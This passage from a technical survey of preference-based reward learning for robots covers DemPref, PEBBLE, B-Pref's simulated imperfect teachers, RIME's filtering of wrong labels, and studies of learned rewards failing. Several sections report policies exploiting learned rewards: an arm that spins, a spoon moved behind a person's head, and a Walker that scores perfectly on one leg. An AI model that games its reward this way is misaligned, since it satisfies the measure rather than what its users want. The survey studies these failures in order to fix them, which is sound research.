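Here $\Phi(\xi_i)$ is the vector of feature totals for a demonstration, and $\beta$ is the degree of trust in the demonstrator. With two features, $\beta = 1$ and a single demonstration whose totals are 3 and 0, the weights (1, 0) become about 20 times as likely as (0, 1) and 400 times as likely as (−1, 0). One imperfect demonstration can thus make a large region of possible rewards very unlikely, which would take a series of comparisons to achieve.

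DemPref then refines its estimate of the weights with comparisons. It computes two new trajectories so that any answer will rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible, the criterion Sadigh and colleagues used for driving in 2017. This calculation can get stuck and return two useless trajectories, especially for robots with many joints. Palan and colleagues therefore keep the demonstration as a third option and ask the person to rank all three. If a new trajectory ranks first, it replaces the demonstration in the next query, so every query includes at least one reasonable attempt.

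In simulation, DemPref needed significantly fewer queries than a standard method that used comparisons alone. Palan and colleagues also ran a study in which 15 participants each spent about 30 minutes training a Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm, to reach for a target. Participants rated the result as closer to what they wanted than that of inverse reinforcement learning, and preferred using DemPref.

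Unlike the Atari work, this study used a physical robot, but the task was simple and the researchers supplied the features. A linear reward over a few sensible features leaves a policy little to exploit, but it can't express anything the features omit. A later account of DemPref, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), adds that demonstrations may miss some of what the person wants, and uses comparisons to fill those gaps.

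### Fresh policies for HalfCheetah

The frozen-reward experiment took up half a page of the Atari paper. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole paper to it, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using small grid worlds and one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, which has to run forward. For HalfCheetah, a scripted teacher answered 2,000 queries over 50 rounds while the policy trained. McKinney and colleagues then froze the reward model and trained fresh policies on it, with the same algorithm and settings. They did this ten times for each amount of original training, with five fresh policies each time.

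With more training between rounds of queries, the original policy improved but the fresh policies got worse. The number of labels was the same throughout, so McKinney and colleagues looked at what the labelled clips contained. With 1 million total training steps, the clips ranged from poor running to good running, but with 8 million, nearly all of them showed good running. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that a reward model trained mostly on comparisons between good runs and better ones may give a fresh policy, which starts by flailing, little guidance on how to get to running. They did not see the same effect when they varied the training time in a small grid world.

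Another grid world showed more clearly how such a failure arises. It has two rooms with a narrow gap between them, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. Original policies usually stay there, so the labels cover little of the outer room and the reward network's scores for it are close to arbitrary. Sometimes a spot in the outer room scores higher than anywhere in the inner room, and a fresh policy goes to that spot. With a single reward network, fresh policies did substantially worse than the original nearly as often as they did substantially better. With the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original.

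If the networks' errors are independent where labels are missing, averaging five networks reduces the spread of those errors to about 45% of a single network's, so a stray score is less likely to exceed the real reward. Many robot methods already average about three networks, which may give them some protection. McKinney and colleagues used a single network for HalfCheetah, so their experiments don't show whether averaging would have kept the fresh policies from failing there.

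They argue that a method whose reward can't train a new policy has learned only a policy, with the reward model as a temporary aid. That may be good enough for a user who wants one robot to do one job. But a user who later wants to switch to a better training algorithm or a different network would have to collect the labels again.

### Accurate reward models, failed tasks

Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it predicts the labeller's choice on pairs it has not seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that this check can reveal little. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took a good policy, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random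 ones, and recorded 324 runs of varying quality. A program labelled all 52,326 possible pairs without error. They then trained a reward model on the labels and a policy on the reward model.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

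In all three tasks, the failed policy scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures.

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recorded runs, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly affected its predictions for those runs, but the spinning arm moved faster than in any of them, so even a small weight produced a large reward. When Tien and colleagues removed inputs irrelevant to the task, including joint angles and speeds, performance improved drastically.

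The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. In nearly all recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so it got closer to the mouth as it moved further back, and the model learned to favor moving further back. Removing irrelevant inputs could not fix this, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant.

Noisy labels made the policy perform far worse, even though the simulated labeller got fewer than 3% of the pairs wrong and the reward model predicted new choices as well as before. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

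Hidden information also hurt performance. In one version of the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model could no longer observe the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. A policy can learn to hold a spoon level without observing the food if its reward penalises spills, but a reward model can't penalise spills that it can't detect. Home robots will often have this problem, because people will judge them by things that their sensors don't register.

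Preference learning failed on the scratching task even with perfect labels, full information and no irrelevant inputs. A scratch requires contact, a minimum movement since the last contact and a limited force, all at once, and the reward network never learned this combination. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred, but programming that input means writing the hardest part of the reward function by hand.

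These results are surprising because 700 human answers were enough for a similar reaching task in 2017. The difference is probably due to when the labels were collected. Christiano and colleagues collected them while the policy trained, so a spinning arm would soon have appeared in the clips, whereas Tien and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policy. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the length of the clips, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing.

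### Asking for labels as the policy changes

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that a person who keeps answering queries during training prevents reward exploitation in Atari. Tien and colleagues tested this on their own tasks. They trained a policy as before, recorded ten of its runs, labelled every pair among these and between these and the old runs, and trained the reward model and the policy a little further. After 50 such rounds, the reward model's predictions were still accurate but the policy still performed poorly. They call the test preliminary, and it was a difficult one because the new labels had to correct a model that had already learned the wrong reward from a large dataset, but it shows that continued querying does not always prevent exploitation. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the recorded runs, but the policy exploited the network they used to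 measure the departure.

When continued labelling works, it may work only for the policy in training. The HalfCheetah rewards that failed with fresh policies came from labels collected throughout training. Those labels corrected the mistakes one policy was making at the time, and a fresh policy can make different ones.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward function and use comparisons to learn a correction to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and have its runs compared with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller that is mediocre but safe. They try to leave the hand-written reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, they favour lowering the score of the rejected run over raising the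 score of the other, since hand-written rewards usually go wrong by scoring something too highly.

Repairing a reward this way took far fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch on benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking. New policies trained on the repaired rewards also mostly did well, although much longer training made the results worse in a glucose-monitoring task. This is the most encouraging answer so far to McKinney and colleagues. But a program supplied the labels, none of the tasks involved a robot, and the method needs a first draft of the reward, which people can't write for many robot tasks.

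Continued labelling can also make a reward model less accurate. In a simulated drawer-closing task, *FLoRA* (2025) shows that ordinary fine-tuning on new preferences distorted scores that had been correct, and it presents a method for adapting the model that addresses this problem. The qualities people want to compare may also change as the robot becomes more capable. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people describe in their own words how one run is better than another. The method can alternate between collecting runs from the latest policy, asking for new preferences and updating the policy, and the descriptions may change from round to round.

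McKinney and colleagues want researchers to report how new policies perform when trained from scratch on the learned reward, alongside the usual results for the original policy. This test needs no new training labels, but it does require a second full training run, which takes much more time and effort on a physical robot than in a simulator. If the task has no written reward, a person also has to judge the outcome.

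## 2021: PEBBLE reuses past experience and explores before asking

Ibarz and colleagues gave their policy a better start with recordings of an expert, which are hard to obtain for many robots. Instead of relying on an expert, PEBBLE has the robot explore on its own for a short time before anyone answers a query, so that the first clips at least differ from one another. Lee and colleagues, who developed PEBBLE at the University of California, Berkeley, also replaced the on-policy algorithm used in 2017 with an off-policy one.

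Exploring first makes the earliest labels more useful. Christiano and colleagues had used a quarter of their labels on clips of untrained robots, and an untrained legged robot mostly twitches on the ground.

The off-policy algorithm lets the robot reuse experience that TRPO would have discarded, provided that PEBBLE keeps the stored rewards up to date.

### Ten thousand steps without a task

For the first 10,000 steps, the robot earns reward only for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. In the DeepMind Control Suite, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, this phase takes ten episodes.

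The formal goal is to visit states with high entropy, which measures how evenly the visits are spread:

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}[\log p(s)]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the density of the robot's visits around state $s$. Nobody can write this density down for a body with dozens of joint angles and speeds, but the distances between stored states give an estimate of it. Suppose the buffer holds $N$ states, and the $k$-th nearest to $s$ is at distance $R$. Then about $k$ of the $N$ states lie inside a ball of radius $R$. In $d$ dimensions the volume of that ball is a constant $c$ times $R^d$, so

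$$p(s) \approx \frac{k}{N c R^d}, \qquad -\log p(s) \approx d \log R + \log\frac{Nc}{k}$$

The last term is the same for every state, and $d$ only changes the scale. Lee and colleagues drop both and use what remains as the reward:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest stored state. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, a later method built on PEBBLE, credit this formula to work by Liu and Abbeel from 2021.

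If a robot lies in a posture it has held many times, the $k$-th nearest state may be only 0.1 away, and the reward is −2.3. If it rolls over into an unfamiliar posture and the distance is 2, the reward is 0.7. As the robot keeps rolling over, the buffer fills with similar states, so the distance shrinks and the reward falls. At a distance of 0.5, the reward is −0.7, and some other movement gives a higher reward.

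The nearest stored state is often the one from a moment earlier, so measuring the distance to it would make almost every state look familiar. Using the $k$-th neighbour avoids this. The logarithm keeps extreme states from dominating, since doubling the distance always adds about 0.7 to the reward, whether from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 1 to 2.

This reward has no connection to any task. It also depends on the units of the observations. A joint speed that ranges over tens of units contributes more to the distance than an angle that ranges over one or two, so the robot can get a high reward for flinging a limb about. Ten episodes of this give the labeller a wider range of movements to compare, though they won't teach a robot to walk.

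### Choosing what to ask

After the exploration phase, training alternates between feedback sessions and practice. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) re-ran PEBBLE on what they describe as its original schedule for Meta-world, with 50 queries every 5,000 steps, for a total of 5,000 queries over 500,000 steps. Exploration takes up the first 2% of the run.

Each session starts with the choice of clips, which last 50 steps in the locomotion tasks and 10 in Meta-world. The program draws a large number of random pairs from the robot's experience and keeps those whose answers the reward model predicts with the least confidence. The measure of confidence is again an entropy, this time of the predicted answer. If $P$ is the predicted chance that the teacher will choose the first clip, it is

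$$H(P) = -P\log P - (1-P)\log(1-P)$$

This equals 0.69 when $P$ is 0.5, 0.58 when $P$ is 0.73 and 0.20 when $P$ is 0.95. The program therefore asks about pairs that the reward model scores almost equally.

If all three reward networks predict 0.5 for a pair, ensemble disagreement ranks that pair last, while PEBBLE's entropy rule ranks it first. Querying the pair helps if the networks lack labels for that kind of behaviour, but if the two clips are equally good, the answer will be close to random. The rule doesn't distinguish these cases because the entropy is the same in both.

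### Fitting the reward and updating the policy

The program adds the new answers to the old ones and refits the reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry prediction and cross-entropy loss. PEBBLE uses three reward networks. *SURF* (2022), which builds on PEBBLE and shares its settings, describes each as having three layers with 256 hidden units. A final tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the rewards can't drift to an arbitrary scale as the networks change.

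The program then relabels the whole replay buffer with the new reward model, and the robot goes back to practising with soft actor-critic (SAC), the off-policy algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018. SAC trains two kinds of network. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The actor is the policy. For each record drawn from the buffer, with state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the critic's loss is

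$$\Big(Q(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma \bar V(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

The term in square brackets is the target: the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state, shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$. That value is

$$\bar V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big]$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from jumping about. The term with $\alpha$ adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. The policy then learns to minimise

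$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a)$$

that is, to favour actions with high estimated value without becoming too predictable. The stored reward doesn't appear in the policy's loss at all. A wrong reward affects the policy only through the critic.

### What an outdated reward does to the critic

Suppose a two-legged robot leans far forward and pushes off with one leg. The teacher's early answers favoured clips in which the body moved right, so the first reward model gives this step 0.8, which the buffer stores. Later the teacher sees clips in which the lean ends in a fall and chooses the other clip each time, so the updated model gives the same step −0.2.

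If the buffer still holds the old reward of 0.8, the next state is worth 5.0 and the discount factor is 0.99, the critic's target is 0.8 + 4.95 = 5.75. With the updated reward it would be 4.75. The robot may lean forward again under the current policy and store a second, nearly identical record with the new reward. A critic that minimises the squared error over both records will predict 5.25, halfway between the two targets. With nine old records to each new one, it will predict 5.65, so the teacher's correction has little effect until the robot has collected enough new experience to outweigh the old.

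Errors also accumulate across steps, because the estimated value of the next state also depends on stored rewards. If every reward along a long stretch of behaviour is too high by 1, the critic's estimate is too high by $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots$, which approaches 100. The policy can keep leaning and falling even though the reward model already scores the lean correctly.

Relabelling passes every stored observation and action through the current reward model and overwrites the reward. The 0.8 becomes −0.2 and the target becomes 4.75 for old and new records alike. The rest of each record stays valid because it describes how the robot's body moved in response to an action, which doesn't depend on the reward. Even records from the exploration phase, which first held rewards for novelty, now give the critic thousands of examples of how the task reward varies across postures and movements.

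Rescoring past records takes some computing but no robot time and no further human answers. PEBBLE scores each record once per update of the reward model, whereas Ibarz and colleagues scored a record every time the algorithm drew it. PEBBLE's method is less work if the algorithm draws the same record many times between updates.

Relabelling makes the stored rewards match the current reward model, even if that model is wrong. If the model gives too much reward for leaning forward, relabelling copies that error into every stored transition in which the robot leans forward. The critic also needs further training before its estimates reflect the new rewards.

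### Results with a scripted teacher

Lee and colleagues ran each test ten times, with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. They compared PEBBLE with SAC trained on the true reward, which shows what the same algorithm can do when it doesn't have to learn the reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy successor to TRPO, and compared it with PPO trained on the true reward.

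The locomotion tests were three Control Suite tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and running with the two-legged Cheetah. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in all three. The reimplemented 2017 method, with up to 2,100 queries, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. Because each method was compared with its own upper bound, SAC's general advantage over PPO can't by itself explain the result.

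In 2017, 700 human labels nearly matched the true reward in eight tasks, but four years later a rebuilt version of the method fell short with three times as many. This may be because the tasks were different and the rebuilt version was not the original program. Researchers also tend to get worse results from a method when they are proposing a rival. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same Berkeley group, made the comparison stricter by giving both methods exploration and ensemble disagreement. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with the largest gains in manipulation, so exploration can't account for its whole advantage.

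Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on six Meta-world tasks, with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 queries. PEBBLE again matched SAC trained on the true reward and beat the rebuilt 2017 method, but it needed many more answers than for walking. This is probably because walking repeats one movement, which a few hundred comparisons can cover well. An arm has to approach an object, make contact and move it to the right place, and the reward model needs labels for every stage. The clips in these tasks were also only 10 steps long, so each answer covered very little behaviour.

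PEBBLE depended on these large budgets. In Meta-world tests by Cao and colleagues, which also used a scripted teacher, its success rate fell below 60% when they cut either the queries per session from 50 to 5 or the frequency of sessions from every 5,000 steps to every 20,000. Over a 500,000-step run, the first cut leaves about 500 queries and the second about 1,250. Answering either number would still be a lot of work for a person.

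### Which parts of the method matter

Lee and colleagues then added the parts one at a time on the four-legged walking task. Relabelling alone made a large difference. Adding the exploration phase made learning faster and raised the final performance. The higher final performance is the more interesting result, because the advantage of better early clips could have faded once the robot could walk. They suggest that the teacher's answers about more varied behaviour help the program learn a better-shaped reward.

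Cao and colleagues, working in another laboratory, found indirect support for the exploration phase. Their method adds a learned correction to a rough reward available in advance, and it omits exploration because the rough reward already guides the robot. With the rough reward set to zero, the method is close to PEBBLE without exploration, and it lagged behind PEBBLE early in training.

PEBBLE has a weak point when it switches from exploration to task training. It keeps the policy it trained during exploration but starts again with a new critic, because the old one estimates future novelty and has no information about the task. The new critic guides the policy poorly at first, so the policy can lose what it learned by exploring. Cheng and colleagues measured the resulting drop in performance in two-legged and four-legged walking, with a teacher that gave the wrong answer 30% of the time.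 In their version, the reward model learns to predict the exploration rewards during exploration. The critic, policy and reward model then all start task training from the same reward, so the program can keep all three. This made the drop smaller and helped the robot recover faster.

The rule for choosing queries mattered less consistently. On the four-legged robot, both entropy and ensemble disagreement beat random choice. Neither did so in the simpler walking and running tasks, which agrees with what Ibarz and colleagues had found in Atari games. *B-Pref* repeated the four-legged test over ten runs and again found both rules better than random choice, although they produced more pairs that the teacher would have called a tie. Asking about close calls evidently uses some queries on pairs that yield little, but on a hard enough task the other queries are useful enough to compensate.

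Lee and colleagues also varied the length of the clips. The robot learned more from comparisons of longer clips than from comparisons of single steps, as in 2017. They attribute this to the added context. For example, a single frame of a raised leg doesn't show whether the robot is taking a stride or starting to fall. But the scripted teacher can add up the true reward over a clip of any length and needs no time to watch it, so the experiment doesn't show which length is best for a person.

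### Fifty answers for a backflip

In separate trials, Lee and colleagues answered the queries themselves. The one-legged Hopper learned to do a backflip from 50 queries. In 2017 a Hopper had needed 900, although the robot and the simulated environment were not identical. A four-legged robot learned from 200 queries to stand and wave one of its front legs.

The trainers could pick the left or right leg by answering differently. They also had a cart spin its pole clockwise in one trial and counter-clockwise in another. These pairs of trials are better evidence than a single backflip, because a robot might stumble on one striking movement during exploration but would be unlikely to produce whichever version the trainer wanted unless the answers guided it.

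The clearest demonstration involved the Walker, a flat, two-legged robot from the Control Suite. Its hand-written reward depends on how high and upright the torso is and how fast the robot moves forward, so a policy trained on this reward could achieve the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 queries answered by people, the Walker learned to use both legs in a gait that looked much more natural.

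The scripted teacher in the main experiments could not have taught the two-legged gait. It compares clips by the hand-written reward, which gives the same total to one-legged and two-legged walks at the same speed and height. The learning curves for the Walker task measure how well PEBBLE recovers this exploitable reward, so an agent can score perfectly while walking in a way the trainers did not want.

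But these human trials had the same weaknesses as the 2017 backflip experiment. The trainers had designed the algorithm themselves, and they judged the outcome from videos without counting successes.

Such reliance on authors is common. Muslimani and Taylor's review of the field from 2012 to 2024, cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), found that researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with human participants other than themselves.

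People outside the Berkeley group later trained robots with PEBBLE. The human experiments in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) used PEBBLE as the baseline. One participant knew preference-based learning and both benchmarks well, and three others were familiar with robot learning. Getting through all the queries took about 22 minutes for moving a point mass to a target and about an hour for closing a door. Those times include waiting while the policy trained between sessions, so they overstate the effort of answering, but a user has to be available throughout.

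Cao and colleagues gave PEBBLE a harder test, using answers from five volunteers to train it to open a window in Meta-world. The volunteers answered 400 queries, 20 at a time, over the first 200,000 steps, with each clip's total reward shown on screen as a rough guide. PEBBLE struggled. Cao and colleagues' own method, which began with a simple reward for bringing the hand closer to the object, learned faster and succeeded more often. They were testing a rival to PEBBLE and reported only one task with human answers, but the outcome is consistent with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose smallest query budget in Meta-world was six times as large.

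### The price of 50,000 queries

If each answer takes 3 to 5 seconds, as it did for contractors in 2017, PEBBLE's query budgets would require the following amounts of human time per training run.

| Behaviour | Queries | Who answered | Time at 3 to 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper backflip | 50 | The authors | 2.5 to 4 minutes |
| Waving a leg, or walking on both legs | 200 | The authors | 10 to 17 minutes |
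| Walking and running benchmarks | 1,400 | Scripted teacher | 70 to 117 minutes |
| Meta-world, smallest budget | 2,500 | Scripted teacher | 2.1 to 3.5 hours |
| Meta-world, largest budget | 50,000 | Scripted teacher | 42 to 69 hours |

The last line is between one and two working weeks of uninterrupted clicking. Each of Lee and colleagues' learning curves is based on ten runs, which would take 420 to 690 hours. The estimate is rough because the contractors watched 1.5-second clips, and a 10-step clip of an arm is shorter. Shorter clips take less time to watch, but two nearly identical gripper movements may take longer to tell apart.

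Money is less of an obstacle, because 50,000 answers would cost about $360 at the rate Christiano and colleagues calculated. But strangers can be paid to answer only if any attentive person can judge the task. If the robot is meant to suit one particular user, that user has to spend the hours answering. OpenAI's team spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the backflip. A good reward for opening a drawer may take much longer, but an engineer could probably write one in 42 hours.

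PEBBLE therefore made it practical for one person to teach gaits and tricks through feedback, but not manipulation, which matters most for useful robots. Later researchers mostly kept its exploration, relabelling and SAC, and changed other parts of the method. *SURF* added unlabelled clips a year after PEBBLE. *PRIMT* (2025), which uses pretrained AI models as a source of feedback, still ran every method in its comparison on top of PEBBLE, with up to 20,000 labels per run. A person would need 17 to 28 hours to provide that many.

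## 2021: B-Pref tests the methods on imperfect teachers

PEBBLE needed thousands of answers for manipulation tasks even though its scripted teacher never made a mistake. Such a teacher makes a method look better than it would with a human teacher, because it can tell apart two clips whose true rewards sum to 20.00 and 20.01, where a person would have to guess. PEBBLE mostly selects pairs that its reward model scores almost equally, and many of these are probably close under the true reward too. The scripted teacher gets them all right, so tests with it show the benefit of hard questions without the wrong answers a person would give to them.

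Later in 2021, the Berkeley group behind PEBBLE released B-Pref, a benchmark in which the teacher can make mistakes. Lee and colleagues would have preferred human labellers, but people are too slow for comparing many methods, so they wrote a program that imitates several human weaknesses, each controlled by its own setting.

### How the simulated teacher answers

The program first checks whether the true rewards of both clips sum to less than a threshold. If so, it skips the query, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful. Otherwise it checks whether the two sums are within a threshold of each other, and calls a tie if they are. If it has neither skipped nor called a tie, it chooses clip A over clip B with probability

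$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^A_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^A_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^B_t\right)}$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of the clip. The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At zero it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it always picks the higher sum. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps more weight, like a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended. Finally, the program flips its answer with probability $\epsilon$.

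Reward scales differ between tasks, so Lee and colleagues tied both thresholds to the robot's current performance. Each threshold is a tenth of what the policy earns on average over one clip. If the Walker earns 400 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 20 points per 50-step clip, and the threshold is 2.

Suppose that in clip A the Walker earns 0.5 per step for 40 steps, then stumbles and earns 0.1 per step for the last ten, for a total of 21. In clip B it earns 0.3 per step for 40 steps, then walks better and earns 0.8 per step for the last ten, for a total of 20. Lee and colleagues tested a perfect teacher and five others with one weakness each. The six teachers would answer as follows.

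| Teacher | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No weaknesses | A |
| Skip | Skips if both totals are below 2 | A |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are less than 2 apart | Tie |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | A with a 73% chance, B with 27% |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B, by 6.2 to 2.4 |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A with a 90% chance, B with 10% |

The Myopic teacher picks B because the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight and the first half of the clip carries only 7%. The Skip teacher would discard a pair with totals of 1.5 and 0.8. Such pairs probably come mostly from early training, since the threshold rises as the policy improves.

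The Stoc teacher errs more often when two clips are close in score. It chooses the worse clip less than 1% of the time when they are 5 points apart, and 48% of the time when they are 0.1 apart. The Mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time, however obvious the answer is. None of the six teachers misunderstands the task itself, whereas the contractors in the 2018 Atari experiments who favoured hitting the ball over scoring did.

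### Wrong answers hurt, ties and skips can help

B-Pref has four tasks. In two, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped learn to walk, and in the other two, the Meta-world arm learns to press a button and to sweep a ball into a hole. Lee and colleagues ran each method ten times with each teacher. They divided the returns by those of the same kind of algorithm trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means learning from answers did as well as learning from the true reward. For the arm, they used success rates instead of returns. They then averaged the middle half of the runs so that one lucky or failed run couldn't dominate.

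PEBBLE mostly beat the 2017 method rebuilt on PPO. Both performed fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which sometimes give wrong answers. On the Quadruped, letting the teacher declare ties or skip queries worked better than having it answer every query perfectly. One possible reason is that choosing between two almost equally good clips trains the reward model to separate them, whereas declaring a tie trains it to score them alike.

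Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE five times with most of these teachers, and with higher error rates. Their results give an idea of the size of the effects. The maximum return in the two walking tasks is 1,000.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
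| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% wrong | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| Mistake, 20% wrong | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

The Mistake rows come from a separate experiment, which used 500 queries for the Walker, 2,000 for the Quadruped, 10,000 for Button Press and 20,000 for Hammer, so only large gaps between them and the other rows mean much. The Quadruped's returns with the Oracle also had a standard deviation of 194. Taken alone, the Skip teacher's lead could be chance, but it agrees with what Lee and colleagues found in ten runs. The damage from wrong answers is much clearer. On Button Press, the agent almost always succeeded with 10% wrong answers but often failed with 20%.

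Label smoothing, a common remedy in machine learning, replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. Lee and colleagues tried it on the Walker with the Mistake teacher, and the gains were marginal. They presented it as the technique used in 2017, but Christiano and colleagues had adjusted the model's prediction, not the label. If the labeller picks a clip that the model scores 5 points lower than the other, smoothing the label reduces the push on the scores only from 0.99 to 0.94, whereas the 2017 adjustment reduces it to 0.11. The marginal gains are therefore weak evidence of whether the 2017 version would have helped.

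### Which pairs to ask about

Lee and colleagues also used the Quadruped to compare rules for choosing queries. They tested random choice, ensemble disagreement, PEBBLE's entropy rule and coverage, which selects pairs that are unlike one another. Coverage joins the observations of both clips in a pair into one list of numbers and measures the distance between lists. It then picks a set of pairs so that every other candidate is close to at least one pair in the set. They also tested two hybrid rules, which first shortlisted uncertain pairs and then applied coverage to the shortlist.

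Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy worked better than choosing them by coverage, by the hybrid methods or at random. Coverage was no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Distance between observations may be a poor measure of how informative a pair of clips is, because two clips of the same stride that start half a step apart look very different when compared frame by frame.

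B-Pref also varied the timing of the queries. Starting with twice or half PEBBLE's usual number of queries per session, while keeping the total the same, made no large difference in most tasks. All the timing tests used the Oracle, so they don't show whether it would be wise to make more queries late in training, when clips are harder for a person to tell apart.

### Filtering doubtful answers

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built on PEBBLE in 2024, is designed to detect and remove wrong answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that differs greatly from a partly trained reward model's prediction is more likely to be wrong. RIME measures this difference as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer and the prediction. When the answer definitely favours one clip, the divergence equals the cross-entropy loss, which is minus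 the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that clip.

Suppose that no correct answer has a loss above $\rho$. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for the opposite answer. If someone flips the answer, its loss must therefore be at least

$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, correct answers have losses up to 0.3 and wrong ones have losses of at least 1.35, so any threshold in between separates them. The gap closes when $\rho$ reaches 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both clips equal odds. If even one correct answer has a higher loss than that, separation is no longer guaranteed.

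RIME can't know which answers are correct, so it takes $\rho$ to be the largest loss among the answers it trusted at the previous update. It then keeps an answer if its loss is below

$$\tau = -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + c_t s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses and $c_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. This last term makes the filter tolerant at first and when new kinds of behaviour appear. RIME also reverses any answer whose loss exceeds 6.9, which means that the model gave the chosen clip a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. It leaves out everything between the two limits.

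With 30% wrong answers, the tolerance shrank considerably, and the threshold settled at 0.97 for the Walker and 0.71 for Button Press. These correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49, so late in training RIME discards nearly every answer that contradicts its reward model's prediction. This is risky when the model is wrong. If a robot exploits the learned reward, the labeller's corrections will contradict the model, and RIME may discard or even reverse them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that wrong selections accumulate. Their main safeguard is to train the reward model on exploration rewards first, so it doesn't start from random scores.

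RIME's filter needed the early training on Walker, where it had 1,000 answers, 30% of them wrong. PEBBLE scored 431, the filter alone scored 457, and the filter with early training scored 741. On Button Press, with 20,000 answers, the filter alone raised success from 22% to 65%, and adding the early training raised it to 80%. A simpler method, which drops a fixed share of the most surprising answers, reached 74%, but it had been set to drop up to 30% of them, which was the true error rate.

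At error rates from 10% to 30%, RIME clearly beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and tied with it on the sixth, Cheetah running. However, Cheng and colleagues doubled the label budget at error rates of 20% and above, and for Hammer at 30% they used 80,000 labels, which would take a person 67 to 111 hours to provide. When they kept to the budgets in the table above, RIME at 30% errors still beat PEBBLE on the Walker (493 to 230) and Button Press (39% to 18%), but it did no better on the Quadruped (117 to 125) and succeeded in only 2% of attempts on Hammer. RIME failed on Cheetah at 40% errors and on the Walker at 45%, even with ten times as many labels.

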